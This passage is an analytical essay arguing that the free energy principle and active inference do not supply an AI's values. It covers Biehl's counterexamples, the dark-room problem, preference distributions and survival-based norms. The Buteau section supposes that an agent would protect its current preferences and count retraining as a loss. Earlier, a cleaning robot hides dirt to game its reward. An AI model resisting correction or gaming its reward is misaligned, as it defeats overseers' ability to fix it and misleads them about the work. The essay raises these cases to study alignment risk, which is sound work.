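F = −ln p*(s, a, λ) + KL[ q(ψ | λ) ‖ p*(ψ | s, a, λ) ]

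where the KL divergence measures the gap between the encoded belief and the correct one. Biehl and colleagues show that step 2 already leaves out terms that some systems with a Markov blanket have. Step 3, which Friston called the free energy lemma, has a worse problem. For the descent on free energy to match the descent on surprise, the gap generally has to stay the same size as the internal and active states change. But the correct belief can depend on what the senses currently register, while q depends only on the internal state. Biehl and colleagues give counterexamples in which no choice of q does the job, so the lemma as stated is false. One could rescue it by letting q depend on the sensory and active states as well. The lemma then becomes trivially true, because one can simply define q as the correct belief.

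Step 5 fails even when step 3 works, because a gap that never changes need not be zero. Suppose the outdoor temperature varies around 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and has no effect on a device in a sealed cellar. Now let every internal state of the device stand for the belief that the temperature outside varies around 10 degrees with the same standard deviation. The gap, which is the KL divergence, is then always 10²/2 = 50 nats. Free energy equals surprise plus 50 everywhere, so the two have the same slopes and the device descends on both in the same way, even though the belief assigned to it is wrong by ten standard deviations. Biehl and colleagues construct another system in which the gap can be as large as one likes.

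They don't claim to have refuted the whole programme. The counterexamples don't apply to later versions of the principle, which attach the belief to the *most likely* internal state given the boundary. But in those versions the boundary alone determines the belief, so it is unclear why we should say that the inside of the system holds it. The critique also doesn't apply to agents that engineers deliberately build to minimise expected free energy, so the two pump agents would work as designed whatever is wrong with the proof.

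### The conditions on noise, history and boundaries

Biehl and colleagues also noticed that "Markov blanket" had changed its meaning between papers. In the 2013 paper it meant that the outside and the inside never act on each other directly. In later papers it meant that they are statistically independent once we know the state of the boundary at that moment. Neither implies the other. One of their examples has just four numbers, which change as follows:

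rate of change of external = −external − ⅔ sensory − ⅔ active + noise

rate of change of sensory = −⅔ external − sensory − ⅔ active + noise

rate of change of active = −⅔ sensory − active − ⅔ internal + noise

rate of change of internal = −⅔ sensory − ⅔ active − internal + noise

The internal and external numbers don't appear in each other's equations. Even so, they still have a correlation of about 0.15 when we know both boundary numbers at some moment, because the boundary carried influences between them in the past and its present state is not a full record of those influences. In another example, the outside and the inside act on each other directly but are independent given the present boundary.

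Millidge and colleagues report Biehl's point that requiring inside and outside to be independent given the present boundary seems to stop a system from storing knowledge inside itself. Suppose an AI assistant has saved a user's address. Its internal state now carries information about the outside world that isn't in its current input or output, so on the later definition the boundary between the two is not a Markov blanket. This is true whether the assistant plans to use the address to help the user or to harm them.

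The blanket is only one of about twenty assumptions that Millidge and colleagues list. The main ones are these:

| Condition | What it requires | Why real systems may not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random shocks follow a bell curve, have a constant size and are unrelated to one another | Shocks in complex systems are often smooth over time or occasionally huge |
| Steady state | The system and its environment keep the same long-run distribution | Organisms age and die |
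| Ergodicity | The system can eventually get from any state to any other | Living things go through changes they can't reverse |
| Markov blanket | The boundary screens off the inside from the outside | X-rays and gravity act on neurons directly |
| Encoded beliefs | The likeliest internal state matches the likeliest external state, one to one and smoothly | Nobody has shown that such a match exists in general |

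They think it unlikely that a brain meets all of the conditions. That may not be a serious problem, since most sciences use simplified models, and the conditions might hold approximately over short periods. But they say it is unknown how well the principle holds when the conditions are slightly violated. AI systems don't seem any more likely to meet the conditions. An AI that its developer retrains every few months is not in a steady state, and neither is the world it works in.

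### Candle flames and moving boundaries

*The Markov blanket trick* (Raja et al., 2021) objects to the boundary the principle relies on, called a Markov blanket. As Ramstead summarizes the argument in *One person's modus ponens* (2022), the principle describes only systems with a Markov blanket, and some interesting systems don't have one, so the principle doesn't describe them. A candle flame is a good candidate for such a system, because gas and heat constantly flow through it and no fixed set of particles forms its edge.

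Ramstead accepts the logic but denies that such systems lack blankets. He cites a proof that as systems get larger, the probability of finding a blanket between two parts approaches 1. These blankets are "soft", meaning they let some influence through, but this leak shrinks towards zero as the system grows. He concedes that Raja and colleagues are largely right about the limits of the version of the principle that relies on a steady state.

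Raja and colleagues also argued that the principle isn't special, because scientists could model the same systems with the maximum entropy principle, under which a modeller chooses the distribution that assumes least beyond the known constraints. Ramstead replies that the two are mathematically equivalent, one describing a system from its own point of view and the other from an observer's. If so, the equivalence helps the free energy principle's standing in physics, but makes it even less likely to contain information about values, since nobody expects to learn from the maximum entropy principle which machines we ought to build.

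The other main reply is to apply the principle to paths, meaning whole histories of a system, instead of to states as the older version does. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) describe this version in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*. Surprise then measures how far a history departs from the expected one, and the system doesn't have to settle into a steady state. Using paths also fixes the problem with the four numbers. If we know the entire history of the boundary numbers, we know everything that passed between the outside and the inside, and the leftover correlation disappears.

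Beck and Ramstead use paths to model a flame burning along a fuse. They take the flame's boundary to be the point between the burned and unburned parts, held at the temperature at which the fuse ignites. The boundary moves, so different bits of the fuse belong to it at different times. They then wrote an algorithm that labels each small part of a system, moment by moment, as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. After training on 200 simulated flames, it could mark out a flame travelling along the fuse and going out. In a simulated cell, it picked out the membrane and the nucleus as separate objects. Some runs gave less sensible results, such as labelling the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these got worse scores on the algorithm's own measure.

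Allowing moving boundaries is a good answer to the claim that flames can't have blankets, but it creates the opposite problem, because almost any collection of particles then has a blanket. Beck and Ramstead say that to find the interesting objects one has to "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" and add a further principle. They add simplicity, preferring the boundaries that give the most compact description of the whole system. So the FEP needs an added principle just to identify objects, which comes before any question of which objects are good.

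The principle also loses content as it is widened to cover more systems. Ramstead and colleagues write that Bayesian mechanics formalises the truism that, on average, systems do what they do on average. They also mention a reading on which anything coupled to something else has a model of it, in a "very trivial sense". I think both groups of critics are partly right, but about different versions. The older, more demanding version was a striking claim about inference that seems to fail for many real systems, while the newer one covers far more systems but implies much less about each.

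Beck and Ramstead's typology would separate the two pump agents. It sorts objects into types by the statistics of their boundaries, which include everything that goes in and out. One agent gives the drug and the other withholds it, so their boundaries differ and they are of different types. But a log of the pump's commands would show the same difference, and neither the log nor the typology contains a reason to prefer one type to the other.

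### Could the exceptions separate good systems from bad ones?

Exceptions to the principle would help an inspector only if helpful and hostile systems broke it at different rates. The example with four numbers suggests we have no reason to expect that. Suppose the external number is a patient's blood pressure, measured as the difference from a safe level, and the active and internal numbers belong to a machine that controls it. All four numbers average zero, so the blood pressure fluctuates around the safe level.

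Adding a constant of 9.17 to the equation for the active number and 5 to the equation for the internal one makes the patient's blood pressure settle at an average of 5 units below the safe level. The constants are part of the machine, and the equations for the patient and the sensor don't change. Adding constants shifts only the averages, so the noise and every correlation also stay the same. The original and modified machines therefore both pass the test of no direct influence and fail the test of independence given the present boundary. The path-based version covers them both. For linear systems like these, the conditions that Biehl and colleagues examine depend on the noise and on how strongly the parts affect one another, not on where the patient's blood pressure settles.

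In real AI systems, whether a system meets one of the free energy principle's conditions might happen to correlate with good behaviour. For instance, AI systems that are closely coupled to the people they work with might be more helpful than isolated ones, and close coupling can spoil a Markov blanket. But close coupling can also be harmful, as it is between a tapeworm and its host or a confidence trickster and a victim. If close coupling did predict helpfulness in some class of AI, we would learn this by studying those systems, and an inspector could then measure the coupling directly without asking whether the principle applied.

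## What happens when preferred states are added to the principle?

Proponents of active inference have a reply to the objection that the free energy principle describes helpful and hostile AI equally well. They point out that an agent minimises free energy relative to a model, and that an engineer can give it preferences along with that model. If the model is good, they argue, the agent will be good too.

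This is true if a "good" model means one with good preferences, but then somebody has to supply those preferences. Friston and others have long used a similar reply to explain why animals don't shut themselves in dark rooms. It is easier to see how preferences enter the theory in that simpler case.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

If living things minimise surprise, they ought to seek out the place where the least unexpected things happen, which would be a dark, silent, empty room. An animal that stayed there would starve, and real animals play, explore and search for food. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

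Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on the signals it receives. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the stadium empty has little to look at but is still surprised. A dark room minimises H(S), the unpredictability of the signals alone, but the principle concerns H(S | m), their average surprise under the agent's model m.

For example, suppose a person can spend each hour in a kitchen, a street, a friend's house or a dark room. The person's model gives each of the first three a probability of 0.33 and the dark room 0.01. A cave beetle's model gives the dark room 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. In nats per hour, this yields:

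| Way of life | Unpredictability of the signals alone | Average surprise for the person | Average surprise for the beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the dark room | 0 | 4.61 | 0.03 |
| Dividing the time equally among the other three places | 1.10 | 1.11 | 4.61 |

The signals alone imply that both creatures should stay in the dark, but their models imply that the person should leave and the beetle should stay. Friston points out in the conversation that cave-dwelling animals exist.

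For this reason, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck et al., 2013) calls the dark-room problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". An agent's prior beliefs, some innate and some learned, determine what surprises it. Low blood sugar and dehydration are surprising in this sense, so a person in a dark room is soon surprised by hunger and thirst.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently repeated the dark-room objection. Lundh (2026) defends the theory against it in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. Drawing on Friston's work, Lundh adds that most of us would first turn on the light in a dark room, because this resolves our uncertainty about what is in there. This kind of curiosity may also lead us to explore the rest of the house, but it doesn't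 explain why we stop at the fridge to eat.

I think this is a good answer to the dark-room problem, but the expectation of food and company didn't come from the free energy principle, which applies to both the person and the beetle. They behave differently in the example because I gave them different probabilities. The textbook explains, in a passage Lundh quotes, that creatures all minimise free energy but behave in "sometimes opposite ways" because their generative models differ. It adds that a model has to specify the conditions the creature prefers, because a creature whose model only copied the outside world would drift along with it.

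*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. For an agent without preferences, free energy is lowest when the agent's beliefs fit the world. Adding preferences moves this minimum, because the agent must also bring about what it prefers. The agent leaves the dark room because of these added preferences.

### Expecting and wanting

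The answer uses "expect" in two senses. I expect rain tomorrow, and if the day is dry, I should change my forecast. I also expect my guests to take off their shoes, but if one walks in wearing muddy boots, I may ask them to take the boots off.

In the conversation, Thornton argues that both ways of choosing the agent's probabilities cause problems. If the probabilities are the frequencies of past signals, the theory makes a real prediction, but it is that agents will head for the dark room. If we can give the agent any probabilities we like, the dark-room problem disappears, but the theory then seems true by definition.

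*The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) discusses a case from Gershman and Daw that makes the first option look especially bad. Someone who has been poor all their life would refuse a winning lottery ticket if they acted to keep their experiences typical. A proponent can reply that the person also has deeper expectations, such as being well fed, which the money would help fulfil. That may be right, but if someone still expects to be well fed after a lifetime of hunger, that expectation is a desire rather than a prediction.

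Sims also describes adding a separate mechanism that seeks rewards. This gets the agent out of the dark room, but a single process then no longer explains both perception and action. It also makes the agent's wants an explicit addition to the principle.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, use separate notation for the two senses. An agent's generative model implies a probability for each observation, and its preference distribution assigns one too. Some papers have written both as P(o), which makes them easy to confuse. Champion and colleagues hold that the preferences aren't part of the generative model, and they call them a target distribution.

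Evidence about what usually happens is a reason to change a forecast, but not by itself a reason to change a target. This matters because proponents of active inference claim as an advantage that an agent could revise its aims in light of evidence, like any other belief. Suppose a household robot aims for the person it looks after to be asleep at midnight, then learns that the person is usually awake at that time. It should lower its forecast that the person will be asleep, but if it lowered its target to match, it would stop trying to keep the house quiet.

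### Four cameras and an elephant

Thornton also imagines four robot cameras that film football matches. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities to their images differently. One day a blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of the picture.

The first robot expects the sharp edges of solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a crisper view. The second expects images made of blobs and does nothing. The third expects texture, so it wanders off and ends up in a back room looking at a tartan flag. The fourth understands football and the world much as we do, so it realises there is a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

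Friston replies that there may be infinitely many possible models, but only one has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that we first have to decide what job the robots are meant to do and over what period to judge them, and that nothing in the theory settles either question. Friston responds that the job is simply to minimise free energy over time.

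For machines, I think this brings back the dark room problem. Suppose a fifth robot faces a blank wall of the stadium, and its model predicts a blank wall. Its average surprise is close to zero, and it can stay there indefinitely as long as it is plugged in. By Friston's standard, it does better than any robot that films the match. A broadcaster would still reject it, because the broadcaster wants footage of the match.

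### Turning a goal into probabilities

If the designer has to supply the preferences, the mathematics allows almost any, as a standard example in AI safety shows. In this example, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't obvious how to write this goal as a probability distribution. Giving all the probability to worlds that contain paperclips would leave open whether 200 are better than ten.

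The solution starts with a utility function U, which gives each possible world w a number that is higher the more the agent wants that world. The preference distribution is then

P(w) = exp(U(w)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(U(w)) over all the worlds, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a fixed amount to a world's utility multiplies its probability by a fixed factor. If each paperclip adds 0.095 to the utility, each one makes a world 10 per cent more probable. If each adds 0.693, each one makes it twice as probable.

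| Comparison | Each clip makes a world 10% likelier | Each clip makes a world twice as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clips against 5 | 1.6 times as probable | 32 times as probable |
| 200 clips against 10 | 73 million times as probable | about 10^57 times as probable |

Of course, nobody thinks that worlds full of paperclips are really this likely. These are targets written in the form of probabilities.

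The construction always works with a finite list of worlds and finite utilities. If the number of paperclips had no upper limit, Z would be infinite and the probabilities couldn't add up to 1, so the designer would have to set a limit or make the value of extra clips tail off. The construction also works in reverse, because the logarithm of a preference distribution is a utility function.

So every preference distribution of this kind has an opposite. Replacing U with −U makes the most probable worlds the least probable. The two agents that control a hospital pump are opposites in this way, since one gives "patient stable" a utility 2.2 nats higher than "patient unstable" and the other gives it a utility 2.2 nats lower. Both are valid distributions because each adds up to 1.

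### The strength of a preference

In ordinary decision theory, an agent that maximises expected utility will make the same choices if we multiply all the utilities by 1,000. This isn't true of an agent that minimises the risk term.

Suppose a machine has to choose between two actions. Action A produces a paperclip with probability 0.99 and action B with probability 0.5. The machine assigns a utility of 0.001 to the paperclip and 0 to its absence. If it maximises expected utility, it picks A, because A is more likely to produce the paperclip. It would make the same choice for any positive utility, however small.

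The preference distribution, however, gives the paperclip a probability of only 0.50025. Action B leads to almost the same probabilities, so its risk is practically zero, while the risk of A is 0.637 nats. The agent therefore favours B, even though it prefers the paperclip.

This happens because the risk term has two parts:

risk = average surprise of the outcomes under the preferences − entropy of the outcomes

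Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is 0.693 nats for B and 0.056 for A, which gives B an advantage of 0.637. A is more likely to produce the paperclip, which adds 0.49 times the difference in utility to its score. A scores higher overall only if this difference exceeds 0.637/0.49, or about 1.3 nats.

| Utility of the paperclip | Its preferred probability | Risk of A | Risk of B | Lower risk |
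|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.637 | 0.000 | B |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.267 | 0.120 | B |
| 1.3 | 0.786 | 0.198 | 0.198 | about equal |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.091 | 0.434 | A |

The designer has to decide both what the agent should prefer and how strongly. Proponents can reasonably see the choice of strength as an advantage. An agent with weak preferences explores and spreads its choices across several options, whereas a pure maximiser would pursue even tiny gains. This may be useful if the agent's goals are slightly wrong. But a weak preference is easy to outweigh whatever it is for, including people's safety.

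### When does it become reward maximisation?

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out how all this relates to reinforcement learning. They write the strength of the preferences as a separate number, β:

preferred probability of state s ∝ exp(β × reward of s)

As β grows without limit, the plans that minimise expected free energy provably also maximise expected reward. If several plans are equally rewarding, the agent picks the one that leaves the widest range of future states open. In the paperclip example, a finite β is enough, because the agent chooses A whenever the utility of 0.001 is multiplied by more than about 1,300.

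Even with very strong preferences, the usual form of active inference is only guaranteed to maximise reward when it plans a single step ahead. It scores a first action by adding up all the sequences of actions that could follow, including those the agent would abandon once it saw where it had ended up. Suppose a driver can take a road that lets them see whether a bridge is open before they choose a turning. When scoring that road, a good planner assumes the driver will look and then choose sensibly, but the usual method also counts plans in which the driver heads for the bridge whether or not it is open.

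A newer version, called sophisticated inference, fixes this by working backwards from the last decision. At each step it assumes that the agent will choose well later, given what it finds. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this version maximises reward over any finite number of steps, again in the limit of very strong preferences.

Both results assume that the agent already knows the reward function, and they hold for any reward function. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for floors with no visible dirt, the robot may learn to sweep the dirt under the rug. Translating that reward into a preference distribution makes "no visible dirt" highly probable, so the robot may still learn to hide the dirt. The "reward function problem" that de Vries describes therefore remains when the reward is expressed as probabilities.

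### An experiment on a nine-tile grid

Much depends on the preference distribution, but researchers have paid little attention to how to choose it, according to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025). The paper compares four ways of choosing it in a simple task. An agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. It can see where it is but has to learn how its actions move it.

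Each episode lasts five steps, counting the starting position, so the agent makes four moves. Six of the 256 possible sequences of moves reach the goal, each with two moves down and two to the right in some order.

The preferences varied in two ways. A "hard" preference put nearly all the probability on one tile, while a "soft" one spread it over several, with more on tiles closer to the goal. Some agents also had a different preference for each step, which marked out a path of intermediate goals. The researchers call this goal shaping. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes:

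| Preferences | Intermediate goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft | Yes | Slower to learn, with some failures even after episode 17 |
| Hard | No | Slower still, with a drop around episode 50; afterwards at least 60 per cent succeeded in most episodes |
| Soft | No | Similar, with a sharper drop around episode 50 but slightly more time at the goal overall |

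The agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals did best, but they learned less about the rest of the grid because they kept to a single route. Agents without intermediate goals eventually found all six routes, and Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if one were blocked.

Agents without intermediate goals also came to rate some sequences that missed the goal above some that reached it, because of the same preference for spread-out outcomes as in the paperclip example. Suppose an agent's preferred probability is 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each of the other eight tiles. A plan certain to reach the goal has a risk of 0.08 nats, and one certain to end on a particular wrong tile has a risk of 4.61 nats. A plan that the agent thinks is equally likely to end on any of the nine tiles has a risk of 1.91 nats, so the agent would choose it over a plan it knows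 will fail.

On a small grid, this curiosity is useful. In the real world, an untried plan may be harmful even when the plan known to fail is harmless. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues expect such agents to be cautious, but this caution applies to foreseen outcomes that the agent's preferences strongly rule out, not to untried plans in general. Other parts of an agent's score also affect how it treats uncertain plans. In this experiment, one of those parts counted against such plans, but not always by enough to rank the successful plans first.

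Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying the preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function in reinforcement learning". Soft preferences are like a reward that increases as the agent approaches the goal, and hard preferences are like a reward given only on arrival. Intermediate goals correspond to a technique called reward shaping. The resemblance is often closer in larger systems, because researchers take the reward from a standard benchmark and make it one of the observations the agent prefers.

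An experiment with ten agents of each kind on nine tiles can't show which design would work best in a powerful AI. But the comparison with reward design doesn't depend on the size of the grid, because it follows from what the risk term measures. If the researchers had put the preferred probability on the bottom left tile, the same algorithm would have steered the agents toward it.

### Does the mathematics rule out hostile preferences?

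The preference distribution might still be less open to hostile goals than a reward function if the rest of the model limited which preferences it could contain. Champion and colleagues found that the model does this to some extent, because when an agent has preferences about both hidden states and observations, the two have to be consistent.

Suppose a household robot has a poor microphone. It registers silence 60 per cent of the time when the person is asleep and 40 per cent when the person is awake. The designer wants the robot to prefer silence with a probability of 0.8. But even if the person were always asleep, the microphone would register silence only 60 per cent of the time. To match the 0.8 preference, the robot would need a preferred probability of 2 for "asleep" and −1 for "awake", which is impossible. Only preferences for silence between 0.4 and 0.6 are consistent with this microphone.

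This restriction doesn't exclude hostile preferences. A robot whose goal is to keep the person awake all night could have a preferred probability of 1 for "awake", which is valid and implies 0.4 for silence. Any distribution over hidden states is valid and implies a valid distribution over observations, so a designer can make any state, however bad, the only one the agent prefers. If each state produces its own unmistakable observation, there is no restriction.

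The restriction rules out wanting a reassuring sensor reading more often than the real world could provide it, but a more realistic model of the robot would allow this bad preference. Suppose we add a third state, "microphone unplugged", in which the robot always registers silence. The robot can then consistently prefer 80 per cent silence, for instance by aiming for "asleep" half of the time and "microphone unplugged" the other half.

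Champion and colleagues are trying to derive the different formulas for expected free energy from a single definition, and they say that working agents can use preferences over either states or observations. They don't present their result as a safety measure.

### Would an agent protect its preferences?

Another reply is that, although people have to supply good preferences, active inference would then help keep those preferences in place. This would be valuable because an AI that can rewrite its own code might change its goals along with its abilities.

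In *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, Buteau (2026) argues that such an agent would penalize large changes to itself. The argument assumes that the agent scores a change to itself as it scores any other plan, and that it lacks the computation to simulate its future self exactly. If it changes how it perceives the world, it becomes uncertain about what it will observe, and the penalty for this uncertainty grows at least with the square of the size of the change.

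A change in preferences has a different cost. The agent uses its current model to predict what its changed self would do, then judges the results by its current preferences. Buteau derives the bound

risk after the change − risk without it ≥ C × (size of the change)²

where C is a positive constant, so doubling the size of a change makes its minimum cost four times as large. The bound holds for sufficiently small changes by agents that already expect to get roughly what they prefer. Buteau also tested the argument in simulations, using models with between 28 and 1,738 parameters.

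Buteau states that these results depend on the agent already being aligned and do not solve the problem of aligning it. The bound is the same whatever the agent prefers. Each of the two pump agents, for example, would score acting on the other's preferences as far riskier than acting on its own. If an agent starts out hostile, the mechanism protects its bad preferences just as it would have protected good ones.

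Adding preferred states could even make a hostile agent harder to correct. Buteau's result is about changes an agent chooses for itself, so it doesn't prove that an agent would resist engineers who tried to retrain it. But if the agent can influence whether the retraining happens, and judges retraining by its current preferences too, it will count being made benevolent as a loss.

The brake on radical change also loosens for what Buteau calls a "desperate" agent, one that foresees failing to achieve what it prefers, because such a change may lower its risk. Buteau thinks an aligned agent would endorse this in a crisis it shared with people. However, a hostile agent might become desperate because people had contained it, and the brake would then loosen when they most needed it.

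### Smuggled values and declared ones

Leventov, who defends the free energy principle (FEP), accepts that it doesn't supply an agent's goals. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, he treats active inference as a theory of agency "merely inspired by the FEP". On his reading, the path-based version of the principle concerns a system's beliefs about what is happening now, while active inference adds beliefs about the future, which are the system's goals. He says the literature often "papers over" this step, and he doesn't find the usual justification for it convincing.

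Some would dispute this, because Friston and colleagues derive expected free energy from the principle for one class of systems. But the preferences in that derivation are the outcomes characteristic of the system, which could be good or bad.

Leventov adds that the assumptions behind active inference are neither arbitrary nor too specific for a general theory of agency. That seems fair. A general theory of agency has to cover agents with many different goals, so it can't specify which goals an agent has.

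Adding values to the theory is fine if one does so openly. A navigation app finds the shortest route to any address, and it is not a flaw in the algorithm that the driver has to enter the destination. The problem is adding values without saying so. For example, an active inference agent would find people's suffering surprising only if its preferences made suffering improbable, so anyone who claims that it will look after people for this reason has assumed those preferences, not derived them from the principle. A designer who says "I gave 'person harmed' a probability of 0.001 because people shouldn't be harmed" makes the same assumption openly, so others can dispute it.

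We can test what the values contribute to the argument by reversing the preference distribution, so that the most preferred states become the least preferred. The agent will still gather information and avoid states that are improbable under its new preferences. Under Buteau's assumptions, it will also still be reluctant to change its goals. But it will no longer look after people, because that behavior came from the preferences the designer chose.

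The designer's job may also become harder as systems become more capable. In a nine-tile grid, a designer can easily point to the tile the agent should prefer. Champion and colleagues point out that when a neural network learns its own hidden states, those states may be tangled together and hard to interpret. A designer who wants to make "person harmed" improbable would first have to find out which states represent a person being harmed.

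## Can survival supply the preferred states?

The human body keeps its temperature near 37°C without anyone having specified that preference, because creatures whose temperature drifted too far died, often before they had offspring. Some proponents of the free energy principle think this answers the complaint that somebody has to supply an agent's preferences by hand. In their view, a system prefers the states typical of it, which are the ones that keep it in existence.

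Leventov's examples of preferred states in humans include surroundings between about 15 and 30 degrees, blood that flows neither too thickly nor too thinly, and certain states of mind. Evolution also gave people deeper goals, such as surviving and having children. These appear in the equations of active inference only through the preferences they produced.

Survival explains well where some preferences came from, but to guide the design of an AI, it would also have to make some preferences better than others.

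### How existing might create a standard

Hohwy argues that it does create a standard, and starts from the problem of error. Suppose an animal reacts to dogs in a certain way and one day reacts the same way to a sheep. It seems to have mistaken the sheep for a dog. But its behaviour fits equally well with a concept that covers both dogs and sheep, in which case it made no mistake. To call the reaction an error, we need a standard for what the animal should do, as well as a description of what it does. A teacher could supply a standard by labelling the dogs and sheep, but it would be the teacher's.

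Hohwy's solution is that any system that persists minimises free energy on average. This brings its guess about the causes of its sensations closer to the answer given by Bayes' rule, a norm for weighing evidence against prior belief. The system can make mistakes because it can depart from the norm at times, but nobody outside it had to supply the norm.

Even if Hohwy's argument works, it gives a norm for what to believe, not for how to treat others. The agent that withholds a patient's drug meets this norm when it correctly infers that the patient is getting worse. The argument also requires existing systems to approach the Bayesian answer. But on the original version of the principle, Biehl and colleagues' device in a sealed cellar can persist while the belief assigned to it stays ten standard deviations wrong.

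Enactive cognitive science, which explains minds by how living things maintain themselves, also offers a norm for action. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) asks how engineers could build artificial agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. It starts from the fact that life is precarious. An organism is a network of processes that sustain one another, and it falls apart if the network stops working. Some events are therefore good for it and others bad, whether or not anyone is watching. A bacterium responds to this difference when it swims towards food and away from poison.

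In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard contrast a cell with a rock. If you split a rock, you get two smaller rocks, and neither does any work to hold itself together. A cell has to take in energy and use it for repairs, and splitting it at an arbitrary point usually kills it. They conclude that whatever helps a system like the cell keep generating itself is useful to that system.

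This seems right but incomplete. Swimming into poison is bad for a bacterium in a way that crumbling isn't bad for a rock, but the free energy principle doesn't capture this difference. *The Problem of Meaning* points out that the principle also covers pendulums and Watt governors (the spinning devices that regulate steam engines), which have nothing at stake. The paper defends the principle as a way to model living agents mathematically, but relies on enactive theory to explain where their values come from.

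### A norm, or a condition for having one?

Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, finds a gap in a similar theory by the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. In McLaughlin's view, something is an organism because it keeps reproducing itself by renewing its own parts, so whatever helps it do this is good for it. Sharpening a knife, by contrast, helps it cut but doesn't benefit the knife. McLaughlin thinks organisms are different because their characteristic activity preserves them. Holt replies that this makes the activity good for them only if being preserved is good for them, which is a value judgement that McLaughlin assumes. The theory would also imply that flames and hurricanes have a good of their own, since they too renew themselves.

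Leventov has made a related point about active inference. If describing it as "normative" only means that agents minimise expected free energy to survive, he would call that a scientific statement, not a normative one.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freestone argues that self-perpetuation is the only real goal, because anything that fails at it disappears before it can achieve anything else. Freestone admits that this is tautological. The argument shows that a system must keep existing to pursue other goals for long, but not that it pursues those goals in order to keep existing. A surgeon has to keep breathing to finish an operation, but its purpose isn't to keep the surgeon breathing. People also sometimes give up their lives for something they value more. Natural selection may explain why this is rare, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken.

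### Good for the worm, bad for the host

Suppose survival does make things good or bad for a system. We still have to decide which system to consider. A medicine that kills tapeworms is good for the host and bad for the worm. In an invented example, the typical states of each give these probabilities to an infected gut and a treated one:

| State of the gut | Probability for the worm | Worm's surprise | Probability for the host | Host's surprise | Total surprise |
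|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| Treated | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 4.71 |

Adding the patient's surprise to the worm's would favour leaving the worm where it is. Doctors treat the patient because they care about the patient and not the worm. The sum could reflect this by giving the patient's surprise more weight, but the free energy principle doesn't determine what the weights should be.

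The same problem arises within a single body. Christensen and Bickhard count cells, multicellular organisms, species and even cities as self-generating systems. Holt discusses apoptosis, in which a cell destroys itself, often to the benefit of the body. A cancer cell that fails to destroy itself may persist and harm the body. With an AI, it isn't even clear what should persist. It could be the running program, the stored numbers that define the model, the product or the company that sells it.

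*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested whether agents that look after themselves will also look after each other. In the simplest task, two simulated agents each have high or low energy. At each step, an agent with high energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to low energy, and it stays there until it gets food. Only one agent, the Possessor, can reach the food, and it chooses between eating it and passing it to the other agent, the Partner.

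The researchers gave the Possessor a "drive", a number that it learned to reduce by trial and error. The drive was the negative logarithm of the preferred probability of its energy state, which was 0.95 for high and 0.05 for low. This is the same calculation as surprise, so high energy gave a drive of 0.05 and low energy 3.00. They then compared four versions of the Possessor:

| Can it observe the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count towards its own? | What it learned |
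|---|---|---|
| No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | Much the same |
| No | Yes | It passed food often |
| Yes | Yes | It passed food mainly when the Partner needed it |

When the Partner's drive counted, the researchers added half of it to the Possessor's own. A hungry Partner then raised the drive of a well-fed Possessor from 0.08 to 1.55, so the Possessor had a reason to share. Without this addition, the Possessor had no reason to respond to the Partner's hunger, even when it could observe it.

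A simulation ended if either agent went ten steps in a row with low energy, so the Possessor could keep its own simulation going by feeding the Partner. But it learned to do this only if the Partner's hunger affected its own drive. The Possessor's preferences didn't include everything its continued existence depended on.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger environments where the agents could move. These simulations were small, but they test fairly directly whether self-maintenance is enough to produce kindness, and in them it wasn't. The researchers had to decide that the Partner mattered and by how much. If they had subtracted half of the Partner's drive instead of adding it, the Partner's hunger would have counted as a benefit to the Possessor.

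### Two people at 37 degrees

A kind person and a cruel one can both keep a body temperature of 37 degrees, eat enough and live to 90. If the preferred states are just those people need to survive, they don't favour kindness over cruelty.

A defender could count everything typical of a person as a preferred state, not just what keeps them alive. This would distinguish a kind manager from a cruel one, but it would treat the cruelty of one as just as "preferred" as the kindness of the other. Suppose the kind manager humiliates a colleague on one day in 100 and the cruel one does so on 60 in 100. A day with a humiliation then has a surprise of 4.61 nats for the kind manager and 0.51 nats for the cruel one. For the cruel manager, a day without one is more surprising, at 0.92 nats.

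Typical states also don't always help a system survive. A smoking habit can sustain itself for decades while shortening the smoker's life. *The Problem of Meaning* gives smoking as an example of a habit, and says that stable habits can ground norms that go beyond staying alive. It also says that many human desires come from social and cultural ways of living, not from basic biological needs.

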